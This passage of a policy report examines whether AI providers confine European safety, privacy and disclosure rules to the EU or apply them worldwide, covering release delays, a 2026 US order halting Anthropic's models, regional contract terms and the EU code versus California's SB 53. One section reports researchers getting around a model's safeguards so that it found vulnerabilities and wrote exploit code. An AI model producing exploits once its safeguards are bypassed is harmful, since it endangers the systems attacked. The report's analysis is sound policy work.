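In the earlier inequality, a company leaves when its profit in the region, P, is less than the cost of staying. The Virginian-Pilot was one of the newspapers that left. Car dealers in Norfolk, Virginia, won't pay to reach a reader in Lyon, so the paper's P was probably close to zero and almost any compliance cost was too high. Its readers in Virginia saw no change. A reader in Lyon avoided the paper's trackers only because the page didn't load.

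Large AI providers earn far more in Europe, so they rarely stay away for good. They usually launch late.

### How often Europe gets a model late

In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. The paper covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares when each reached the US, the EU and the UK. It found that 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

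The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases in total. They seem to have counted the EU and the UK separately, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26.

They used public sources to judge the most likely main reason for each case, because regulation could have coincided with a delay without causing it. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law and especially its limits on training with personal data. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. This method relies on public information, which is often the company's own explanation, and a company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame regulation.

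The comparison with the UK is a partial check, because British data protection law is still close to the EU's. The EU is the larger market, so companies should be more eager to launch there, yet it had more delays. The researchers think this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models. Language may also have contributed, since a product built in English needs no translation for Britain.

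*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) attributes the whole 11% to data protection rules, but the researchers attribute less to them. If regulation caused the same share of delays in the EU as in the full set, it affected about 9% of releases there.

The GovAI study's summary gives the length of only one delay. In 2024, users in the EU waited 71 days for the web app of Claude 3 Opus, at the time the highest-ranked model on an index that combines many benchmarks. Developers in the EU could use the same model through Anthropic's API on the same day as Americans. The cause of the delay therefore concerned the consumer product more than the model. Users in the UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

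Delays became rarer over time, and the researchers found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. They suggest this happened because companies had built up their compliance teams and regulators had made the rules clearer.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models were in force for only the last ten months of the data, before enforcement began. Figueiredo (2026) reported in the regulatory news service MLex that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create new barriers. So far, the study is evidence about how providers respond to privacy law, and we can only guess how far its findings apply to safety rules.

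### The best-known European delays

The table draws mainly on Jackson's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (2025) and Kroet's *No downside for EU consumers from blocking tech giants' AI tools*.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Bard, Google's first chatbot | Google postponed the launch in 2023; its successor, Gemini, also came late | For Bard, privacy concerns at the Irish regulator |
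| Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | Arrived in spring 2025, about 18 months after the US launch | The Irish regulator's questions about training on users' data |
| AI Overviews, the AI summaries in Google Search | Arrived nine months after the US launch, at first in eight of the 27 member states | Google complained of the regulatory burden |
| Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices | Arrived in spring 2025 with the iOS 18.4 update | Uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act |
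| Llama 4, Meta's downloadable models | Meta released them in April 2025 everywhere except Europe | Meta had earlier blamed "unpredictable" regulation |

None of the specific laws in the right-hand column is an AI law, despite the title of Jackson's article. The Irish data protection regulator is prominent because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. The Digital Markets Act, which Apple blamed, is a competition law that makes the largest platforms open their products to rivals.

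Meta AI shows how hard it is to separate the effect of regulation from an ordinary staged launch. It appeared in the US in September 2023, in India in June 2024 and in the UK that October. India waited nine months even though the GDPR doesn't apply there. If Europe would have waited about as long anyway, regulation explains only the second half of its delay. But Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, reports that Meta tied its European problems in June 2024 to the GDPR and to the Irish regulator's requests about its plan to train its model on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

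A month later, Meta announced that it would hold back its most powerful models in Europe, according to AFP's *Meta will delay latest AI in EU over 'unpredictable' regulation* (2024). The next generation was to be multimodal, able to handle images or sound as well as text. This fits the GovAI finding that regulation was a greater barrier for images, audio and video than for text.

Meta excluded Europeans from Llama 4 through the licence, the contract that gives people permission to use the models. The provider of an online chatbot can check a user's apparent location at every visit, but model weights keep working wherever someone copies them, so the exclusion relies on people following the licence. It will probably stop a bank in Frankfurt, which has lawyers to review licences, but probably not a hobbyist.

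### Why a company might wait even if its product is lawful

Suppose a provider expects a new feature to earn $10 million a month in the EU. Its lawyers think the feature is probably legal, but they see a 5% chance that launching now would lead to a fine of $1 billion. The expected cost of the fine is $50 million. The regulator has promised guidance that will settle the question. (All these figures are invented.)

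Let m be the number of months until the guidance arrives, r the monthly profit from the feature, q the chance of a fine and L its size. If waiting removes the risk, the company does better to wait when

m × r < q × L

The company holds the feature back if the guidance is four months away, because waiting costs $40 million, but it launches and takes the risk rather than spend $80 million on an eight-month wait.

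Europeans may get the feature in this example late even though it has a 95% chance of being lawful. Vague rules increase q and can cause delays even when they require little, while a strict but clear rule may cause none because the company can work out the cost of complying before launch. That would help explain why delays became rarer as regulators clarified the law.

### Do Europeans lose anything?

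Consumer and privacy groups don't see a late product as a loss. Sébastien Pant of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Kroet that if companies can't guarantee that their AI products respect the law, "then consumers are not missing out". Pant argued that such products are not yet safe to release in the EU and that companies should adapt them to the law before launch. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, said that people using Facebook don't expect it to train AI on their personal data.

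The companies say they are just being prudent about several overlapping laws, according to a summary by CEPA, a think tank. Many European policymakers suspect them of slowing their launches to turn people against the rules. The GovAI data fit the companies' explanation somewhat better. By early 2026, the US and the EU had been arguing over digital rules for more than a year, so if companies were delaying launches to make a political point, delays should have become more common. Instead, delays had stopped, at least for publicly released models.

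Pant's argument is strongest when the dispute is about something the product does to its users. For example, the Irish regulator took X to court over training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, so Europeans gained a protection without losing the chatbot. The argument is weaker for Apple Intelligence, because a feature that might break a competition law isn't necessarily unsafe for its users. It also doesn't apply to a company that delays a launch because nobody can tell it what the law requires.

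Euroconsumers, which represents people in Belgium, Spain, Portugal and Italy, does not go as far as BEUC. It reported that one in three people in its survey were very concerned about the growth of AI, but it also asked authorities to give companies clear guidance so that Europeans would not be "deprived" of innovation. GovAI co-author John Lidiard made a related point to Markeviciute, that policymakers should count delayed access as a drawback when they design AI rules. Neither Lidiard nor Euroconsumers called for abandoning the protections.

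### What withholding means for safety

While a provider withholds a product, people in the region have neither the product nor a safer version of it. People elsewhere see no change, because the provider hasn't altered anything. Both forecasts are wrong in this case, since the strict rule hasn't spread and the provider has no improved version to limit to the region.

Delaying or withholding a product can still be a reasonable result for the region if the product harms its own users. If a companion chatbot is bad for teenagers, keeping it out of Spain protects Spanish teenagers for as long as it stays unavailable there.

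Withholding a model from a region does much less to protect people there from harms that cross borders. Suppose a model is very good at finding weaknesses in software, and its provider withholds it from the EU because of a strict security rule. A criminal outside the EU can still use it to attack a hospital in Madrid, while the hospital's security staff can't use it to find the weakness first. A delay can also hold back a safeguard, as happened with ChatGPT's age prediction.

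A provider usually launches the product after a delay, and it doesn't have to decide until then whether to offer the region a separate version. If it launches the American product unchanged, it may have gained only legal certainty from the delay.

### In June 2026, Washington cut off everyone

In 2026, security decisions replaced privacy law as the main reason some people couldn't use the newest models. The largest interruption began in the United States.

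On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

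Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all users, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A geofence would not have helped because the order depended on nationality. An IP address or a bank card may show that someone is in Chicago, but the order covered a French student there and not an American student in Paris. In the inequality, F, the cost of keeping two versions, was prohibitively high that evening, although a company with a few months to check passports might have managed to keep both.

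The letter gave no specific reason. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that a standard this strict would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied it to everyone.

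The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), which were US organisations. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to users worldwide.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique described in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic announced no regional exceptions, so a programmer in Nairobi got a stricter filter after the American government intervened.

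A classifier sits in the product layer, so Anthropic could have confined it to some countries, and the cost of a second version is probably not why it didn't. An attacker could have used a VPN to reach the laxer version. A safeguard against cyberattacks is useful only if it covers everyone who might attack, so a provider has a reason to apply it everywhere, which it doesn't have for cookie notices.

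Europeans were alarmed to lose access overnight. The Decoder reported that the European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory". According to an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the order was probably not aimed at Europe. Export control was the only legal tool immediately available, and such controls work by restricting foreigners. In practice, the models were unavailable in the US as well as in France.

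### GPT-5.6 began with about 20 companies

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The request came from the offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The offices cited security concerns and were still building a system for testing new models. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

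OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 government-approved companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. Everyone else had to wait, both inside and outside the US. After government experts tested the model, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July.

Accounts differ on who made the decision. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. An executive order of 2 June does bar mandatory licensing of AI models. OpenAI said that it ran the limited preview at the government's request and that this was not how it preferred to release models. Given what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as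 more than a suggestion.

### The EU's cybersecurity agency waited three months for Mythos 5

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wanted access to Mythos to test what the model might do to European computer systems. No European consumer rule blocked that access. Anthropic chose who could join Project Glasswing, and from June it also needed to satisfy the US government.

- In April, Anthropic presented the first Mythos model and limited it to vetted organisations.
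- In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access. Anthropic declined to attend a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. OpenAI, meanwhile, gave the Commission access to a new model of its own, according to IAPP.
- At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports. The two sides then had to agree on how to keep the model secure at the agency, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.
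- In June the American order shut the model down. When the controls ended, only approved US organisations got Mythos 5 back at first.
- On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it.

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* puts ENISA's wait for Mythos at five months, counting from the April announcement. Mythos 5 came out in June, so the wait for that version was three months. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

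European law may have helped ENISA eventually get access to Mythos. In May, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would secure access to the model, if needed, once the office's enforcement powers began in August. ENISA received it about five weeks after those powers began. But Anthropic had offered access before then, and the Commission has not said whether pressure was the reason ENISA got the model.

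The access is also partial. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence and doesn't have the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute, which was among the first bodies outside the US to test the original Mythos, reportedly didn't get 5.1 either.

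## Do terms, data use and safety disclosures differ by region?

A chatbot's users in Germany and the United States usually accept different contracts. The large American providers write separate terms for Europeans or add a European section to their general terms. The French company Mistral AI also has separate *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026), and people elsewhere accept another version.

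### What the contracts change

The table compares OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* with its *Terms of Use* (2026) for most other countries. It also compares the US version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) with the version for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, which took effect ten days earlier. The last row uses the *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI.

| Provider | EU users | US users | Same for both |
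|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Irish company; law and courts of the user's own country | US company; arbitration and California law | Can opt out of training; minimum age 13 |
| Anthropic | Irish company; Irish law, in Irish or local courts | US company; California law, in San Francisco courts | Can opt out of training; minimum age 18 |
| SpaceXSI | US company; Irish law and courts | US company; Texas law and courts | Can opt out of training when logged in; minimum age 13 |

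Google and Meta divide their users in much the same way. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) covers the terms of six AI services as an EU consumer would have seen them in November 2025. Google named Ireland as the jurisdiction and accepted that the consumer's local law applies. Americans contract with Google LLC under California law. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded that developers in Europe contract with Meta's Irish company and those elsewhere with Meta Platforms, Inc. Any claim against the Irish company must go to Irish courts.

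DeepSeek was the exception among the six services. Pandit and colleagues found that it applied only Chinese law, wherever the consumer lived.

Splitting a contract by region costs even less than splitting a cookie notice, because the company doesn't have to detect where anyone is. OpenAI's European terms apply to people who reside in Europe, and a court can work out where a user lived if a dispute arises. The Brazilian exchange student in Lisbon may be hard to classify, but OpenAI doesn't have to classify her before she starts typing. F in the earlier inequality is therefore little more than the lawyers' fees for a second document.

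Minimum ages can differ by country even under the same wording. OpenAI and SpaceXSI both require users to be at least 13, or older if their country sets a higher age, so a 14-year-old may be eligible in one country but not in another. Google publishes a list of minimum ages for managing one's own account, including 13 in the US and 16 in Germany.

### One dispute clause in two versions

OpenAI's dispute rules show how far apart two versions of a contract can be. In paraphrase:

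| If you live in the EU | If you live in the US |
|---|---|
| If we can't settle a dispute by talking, either of us can go to your local courts. The law of your country applies. | If we can't settle a dispute by talking, a private arbitrator decides it. You give up jury trials and class actions. California law applies. |

Americans can refuse arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, and they can still use small claims courts. Few people are likely to read far enough into the terms to learn this. The arbitration clause may keep some complaints about harm from chatbots out of open court, although it doesn't bind a state attorney general.

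Europeans also get a promise that OpenAI will provide the service with "reasonable skill and care". Americans get it "as is".

Cancellation rights follow the law even more closely. Anthropic gives Europeans 14 days to cancel a subscription. The US version of its terms, which also covers many other countries, gives seven days to residents of Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Taiwan, but no such period to Americans. Anthropic could have simplified the contract by offering everyone 14 days, but it evidently preferred to match each country's law.

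The European version is worse for the user in at least one respect, because it forbids any commercial use of the consumer service and the American version doesn't. Pandit and colleagues also found that all six services made European users solely responsible for what the model produced, and they argue that such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law.

Some regional clauses concern safety directly. SpaceXSI uses age checks for Grok users in Australia and may block adult content until it knows that a user is 18. Elsewhere it promises safeguards for minors "as required by applicable law", so a teenager's protection depends on where they live. The Australian section also lists banned material, including child sexual exploitation material, but SpaceXSI's general terms prohibit illegal uses everywhere, so the list doesn't imply that such material is allowed elsewhere.

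### Most chatbot users can opt out of training

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI let people in both regions stop the company from training models on their conversations. Google also offers an opt-out, according to Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*

The GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the effect on the person, but people can then object. In its *Europe Privacy Policy Addendum* (2025), xAI relied on this ground for training and told Europeans they could object in their settings. Americans have no general federal right to object, yet they get a similar setting, so at first sight the European right seems to have spread.

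But the default is also the same in both regions, and it favours the company. Conversations are used for training unless the user objects. Anthropic introduced this default for consumer accounts in both regions in autumn 2025. Even after a user opts out, both versions of its terms allow training on conversations that the user has rated or that Anthropic has flagged for safety review.

Most people probably never change the setting, so k, the cost of extending it to each American, is small. Companies would lose much more data under a rule that required them to ask first, so their willingness to give everyone an opt-out is weak evidence that they would give everyone an opt-in.

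### Where the data rules do stop at a border

Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online services' terms, found larger differences among social networks. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech* (Naidu, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the adverts and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from the change. Users in the US and elsewhere could not opt out.

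Naidu (2025) reports in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that the new policy also allowed Instagram to use posts, comments and AI conversations to develop Meta's AI. Instagram removed an earlier assurance that it wouldn't share identifying details such as a username with third parties unless the user had put them in a message to the AI.

This is the clearest regional difference in data use among the AI providers. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so k would be high if it treated Americans as it treats Europeans. It could also already separate the two groups. EU law doesn't apply in South Korea, so that country's place on the list suggests that Meta looked at each country's law and enforcement. A group of 36 civil society organisations, nearly all American, asked the Federal Trade Commission to suspend the programme.

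European law delayed Meta's training on public posts and changed how people could refuse it, but didn't stop it. Meta started using Europeans' public posts on 27 May 2025 unless they opted out, according to Fortune's *European users’ public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025). Meta gave them an objection form and excluded public data from the accounts of EU users under 18 (Meta, 2025). Meta's *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe* ties the right to object to the legal ground the company relies on under EU and British law.

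LinkedIn offers only limited evidence of regional differences, because its treatment of Europeans and Americans differed mainly in timing. Naidu reports that in 2025 LinkedIn began using profiles and public posts for AI training in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong, with an opt-out. It was already doing this elsewhere, and had given Americans a similar opt-out in 2024. Europeans therefore had an extra year before the training started.

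According to Somantix Ledger, a newsletter that tracks terms of service, Meta split its AI terms into four regional versions but added six prohibitions from the EU's AI Act to its worldwide usage policy. The prohibited uses include social scoring and collecting facial images from the internet for recognition databases. If that is accurate, it is a small de facto Brussels Effect. The change places little burden on Meta, because few ordinary customers want to do these things and the prohibitions restrict what users do with the model without requiring Meta to change it.

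### What the EU asks providers to hand over

Safety disclosures vary by region in a different way. One jurisdiction may require a provider to publish a document, while another may require it to send the document to officials who keep it confidential.

In the EU, the details are in a three-chapter code of practice for general-purpose models, which came out in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission. Signing is voluntary. The AI Act's duties apply either way, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet them.

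- **Transparency:** The provider fills in a form about the model's design, training data and energy use. The AI Office can ask for it, and companies that build on the model get part of it. The code encourages providers to consider publishing this information but doesn't require it.
- **Copyright:** The provider adopts a policy for respecting copyright when it collects training data.
- **Safety and security:** This chapter covers only the most advanced models. The provider writes a framework for judging and reducing large-scale risks, then a report on each model. Both go to the AI Office, along with reports of serious incidents.

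The public gets much less, because under the safety chapter providers publish summaries of the framework and the model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Act separately requires providers to publish a summary of training content, whether or not they signed.

When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta had refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

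Refusing to sign doesn't exempt Meta from the Act. It has to show in some other way that it complies, and outsiders know less about what it is sending to EU regulators.

### What California requires providers to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Within 30 days of a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons.

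When one of these companies releases a new frontier model, it must also post a report summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can remove trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

| Information | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
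| Company's safety framework | Full version to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Published, with redactions allowed |
| Risk assessment of a new model | Full report to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Summary published at release |
| Serious incidents | Report to the AI Office | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services |

Suppose a provider tests whether a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Under the EU code, the provider gives the AI Office a detailed account of the method, the results and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable, and officials must protect the trade secrets in it. Under SB 53, the provider posts a summary of the assessment on its website. People in the EU may therefore learn about the test from a page that California law requires, while the fuller report to the AI Office stays confidential.

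California also keeps some safety disclosures confidential. Companies send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and the state's public records law doesn't cover these summaries or incident reports. So a provider may have to tell Californian officials about a dangerous model that it uses only internally, but the public may not find out.

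SB 53 accounts for only part of what companies now publish. OpenAI issued a system card, a report on a model's risks and safeguards, with GPT-4 in March 2023. For companies that already did this, the law mainly made a voluntary practice harder to drop. Its effect is clearer in documents companies wrote to comply with it, such as the compliance framework Anthropic published in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect.

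Privacy law has produced similar documents. SpaceXSI's *CCPA Transparency Report*, published under California's privacy law, records 229,589 downloads of account data through the company's own tools in 2025. The law protects Californians, but people elsewhere can also read the report.

### Would open weights change what Meta owes the EU?

Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model at the time, on 12 October 2026. Developers could use it through Meta's programming interface, but Meta hadn't said whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that this matters in Europe because Article 53 of the AI Act exempts providers of free and open models from giving the AI Office some of the documentation that other providers must supply. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage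 information under a licence that is actually open.

The exemption exists because people can inspect an open model for themselves. But published weights don't show what data Meta trained on, so even an exempt provider needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content.

The exemption probably wouldn't cover Muse Wonder anyway, because it excludes models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta says Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work, so its training probably exceeded that threshold. Unless Meta could rebut the presumption, it would have to produce the full documentation and a risk assessment whether or not the weights were open.

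The choice matters more for Meta's smaller models. Constantin notes that Meta has released the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model but kept its flagship closed. If the smaller model falls below the systemic-risk threshold and has a genuinely open licence, Meta can avoid some of the European paperwork for it.

SB 53 makes no exception for open weights. If Muse Wonder is above California's higher computing threshold, Meta must publish a safety report on it there, whether or not it releases the weights. Europeans could then read that report even though Meta signed no part of the EU's code.

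### ChatGPT's risk assessment is due in January

The Digital Services Act adds another disclosure duty for OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reports that OpenAI must assess ChatGPT's risks every year, including illegal content and threats to fundamental rights and public security. Some of these risks overlap with what OpenAI already tests before releasing a model, but the law covers the service people use, including how it presents search results and who uses it.

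OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with this law, so it has not yet published an assessment of ChatGPT under it. The public may have to wait much longer, because a company first sends its assessment to the regulators and an independent auditor then reviews its compliance. The company has three months after receiving the audit to publish both the assessment and the audit, and it can remove confidential information from the public copies.

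The first platforms under these rules were designated in April 2023, and most of their reports became public in November 2024. At that pace, the first public report on ChatGPT would appear in about March 2028. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models covered in the report several times.

The reports can still be useful outside the EU. For example, a Canadian regulator that can't require a company to produce such a report can read the one the company wrote for the EU.

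### System cards are the same everywhere

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally publish one system card (Google calls it a model card) for each major model. They don't appear to publish separate European and American editions. The documents that Aaronson and Moreno compared, including OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro, are single reports for readers everywhere.

Terms, data use and safety disclosures differ far more between companies than between regions. Aaronson and Moreno found that OpenAI discussed emotional dependence and signs of mental distress in its technical documents, while xAI concentrated on large-scale harms and gave little detail about protecting individual users. DeepSeek mostly explained how it had built its model. Wherever they are, readers can learn more about how a chatbot handles a suicidal user from some companies than from others.

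A provider has little reason to write a separate model card for each region. The card describes tests of a model that all regions share, so a second edition would repeat most of the first. Hiding a European edition from Americans would also be nearly pointless, because any reader could repost it. Contract rights are easier to limit by region. For example, Anthropic gives customers in Germany 14 days to cancel a subscription, and Americans can read that clause but can't use it.

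Contracts vary a lot by region, while published safety reports vary little, because once a law requires a company to publish a report, people everywhere can benefit from it and the company saves almost nothing by restricting access. A confidential report can improve safety elsewhere only if regulators act on it or the company changes the model it uses across regions in response to the findings.

But a worldwide card doesn't prove that users get the same protection everywhere. Most of these reports describe tests of the model and some of its safeguards, but don't list which filters and age checks run in which countries. A company could publish one card for Grok or ChatGPT and still switch off a safeguard in Ohio, and readers of the card might not be able to tell.

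## Which AI safety rules can be confined to one region

Websites with a worldwide audience seem to drop the cookie notice for Americans at least about half the time. Whether AI providers will do the same with a European safety rule depends on how closely the rule resembles a cookie notice. Some rules resemble it closely, but rules about the most severe harms mostly don't.

### What made cookie notices easy to confine

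Cookie notices have four features that gave websites both a reason and a way to show them only in Europe:

- A second version costs almost nothing.
- The notice interrupts people.
- Each refusal can reduce the site's advertising income.
- The duty attaches to a single visit, so a site can decide whether to comply each time a page loads.

A chatbot filter, an age check and an on-screen notice are also easy to confine to one region, because engineers can turn them on or off by location, but a change to training is hard to confine. The web studies offer little evidence about rules that are hard to confine, since almost everything they measured was easy to vary by region. The best hint comes from Peukert and colleagues, who found that websites cut back on outside services even where the GDPR didn't apply. This suggests that changes deep inside a product tend to reach everyone.

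Extra refusals probably annoy chatbot users at least as much as cookie banners annoy website readers, because a refusal withholds the answer the user came for. A "this is an AI" notice doesn't withhold an answer or need a click. It is closer to California's "Do Not Sell" link, which spread further than the European cookie notice. So the web evidence gives some support to Engler's forecast that chatbot notices would spread.

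Advertising matters less for most AI providers. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from subscriptions and business customers, so a safety rule costs them money mostly by driving away customers or using computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If a regional law required monitoring that heavy on every conversation, the provider would have much the same motive to confine the monitoring to that region as a website that depends on advertising. Meta, which does depend on advertising, kept its use of AI conversations for adverts out of the EU, the UK and South Korea.

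The cookie-notice analogy is weakest on the point about single visits. A cookie notice protects the person who sees it, so a visitor in Lyon loses nothing when the site hides the notice from visitors in Ohio. A safeguard against biological weapons, like Anthropic's filter against cyberattacks, protects people who may never open the chatbot, so it does little good if it runs only in one region. A provider that ran such a safeguard only in Europe could satisfy the letter of a European law while defeating its purpose, and it might be blamed if something went wrong.

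The cookie evidence suggests that providers are somewhat more likely than not to confine a rule with all four features to one region. It doesn't support any prediction about withholding, and it comes from thousands of websites, most of which broke the rules even inside the EU. The EU's AI Office supervises far fewer companies, so an AI provider with a careless geofence is more likely to be fined.

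### What to expect of nine kinds of rule

Under the earlier inequality, a provider extends a rule beyond the region when N × k, the cost of applying it to N users outside the region, is less than F, the cost of keeping two versions. The table applies this to nine kinds of AI safety rule. The evidence from cookie notices and Grok is mainly relevant to the first three rows. The other predictions rest on reasoning about costs, since nobody has measured what providers do in those cases.

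| Rule | Step it affects | Expected response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notices and labels on output | What the user sees or downloads | Apply to all, by a small margin | Both costs are tiny, and few users mind |
| Blocks on a class of output | Filters or refusal training | Confine if the output is legal and popular elsewhere; otherwise apply to all | A filter can run by region, and lost uses raise k |
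| Age checks | Sign-up and account settings | Confine checks of identity documents; apply lighter checks to all | Document checks put users off, and legal ages differ |
| Limits on training data | Start of training | Apply to all, or withhold | A second version needs a second training run |
| Tests before release | Between training and launch | Apply to all, though launch dates may differ | The cost doesn't grow with the number of users |
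| Safety training | Late in training | Apply to all, unless it makes the model much less useful | A second version needs its own training and tests |
| Security of model weights | Storage and data centres | Apply to all | A thief needs only one copy |
| Incident reports | After something goes wrong | Confine the report; apply any repair to all | Each regulator asks for its own report |
| Decisions to stop training | Before there is a product | Apply to all | There are no users to sort |

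Suppose a European rule requires a provider to spend $5 million testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons. (The figures in this section are invented unless a source is named.) After that, covering another 500 million people outside the EU costs nothing more, so k is zero and one version is cheaper however small F is. Roughly the same is true of security. The provider also has another reason to protect every copy of the model equally, since strong security in Frankfurt achieves little if the same weights are less secure in Virginia.

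Providers may limit visible labels to regions that require them but apply invisible, machine-readable marks everywhere. A visible label on a deepfake can put off the person who made it, so a provider has some reason to omit it where the law allows. A machine-readable mark bothers almost no one. Marking only images made for users in Europe would also miss an image made in Ohio that later appears on a Paris news site.

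A limit on training data can depend on whose data it is rather than on who uses the model. When X agreed to stop training Grok on Europeans' public posts, it could leave those posts out of the model that everyone uses, without building a separate one for Europe. Europeans got the privacy benefit, but any loss of quality would have affected users everywhere. By contrast, a rule against training on dangerous virology data would achieve nothing unless the data were left out of the model entirely.

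Incident reporting varies by region more than incident response does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a single response plan for safety incidents. Staff investigate an incident, fix the cause, and check which laws require them to report it. People in a country with no reporting law also benefit from the fix, but their government may never hear about the incident.

Rules that are hard to confine are also the most likely to make a provider leave. Suppose a rule would damage a model so much that applying it worldwide would lose the provider $2 billion a year in business outside the EU. The provider earns $1.5 billion a year in the EU and would pay $200 million to comply there. If a $5 million regional filter can meet the rule, the provider stays and confines the rule to the EU. If confining the rule instead requires a second training run for $3 billion, the cheapest way to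 stay is to apply the rule everywhere. That costs $2.2 billion, more than the provider earns in the EU, so it withholds the product there. A high F therefore makes a rule spread only when the rule doesn't damage the product too much.

### A second model tuned for one region

Safety training comes late in a model's development, so it is easier to vary by region than it appears from the table. A provider can train the finished model a little further for Europe without repeating the expensive early stages.

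Suppose the European version of each model needs $2 million of extra training and $3 million of testing, and the provider releases four models a year. F is then $20 million. With 500 million users outside the EU, the two options cost the same when k is four cents. If the European training makes the model refuse things people want, the provider keeps two models when those refusals cost it ten cents a user, but gives everyone the European one when they cost two cents.

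Testing the second model needn't cost as much as testing a new one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats versions that share the same underlying training run as one model. The company repeats its full assessment of dangerous capabilities only if a later version has gained abilities that could undermine the case for its safety. Extra refusal training would rarely add such abilities.

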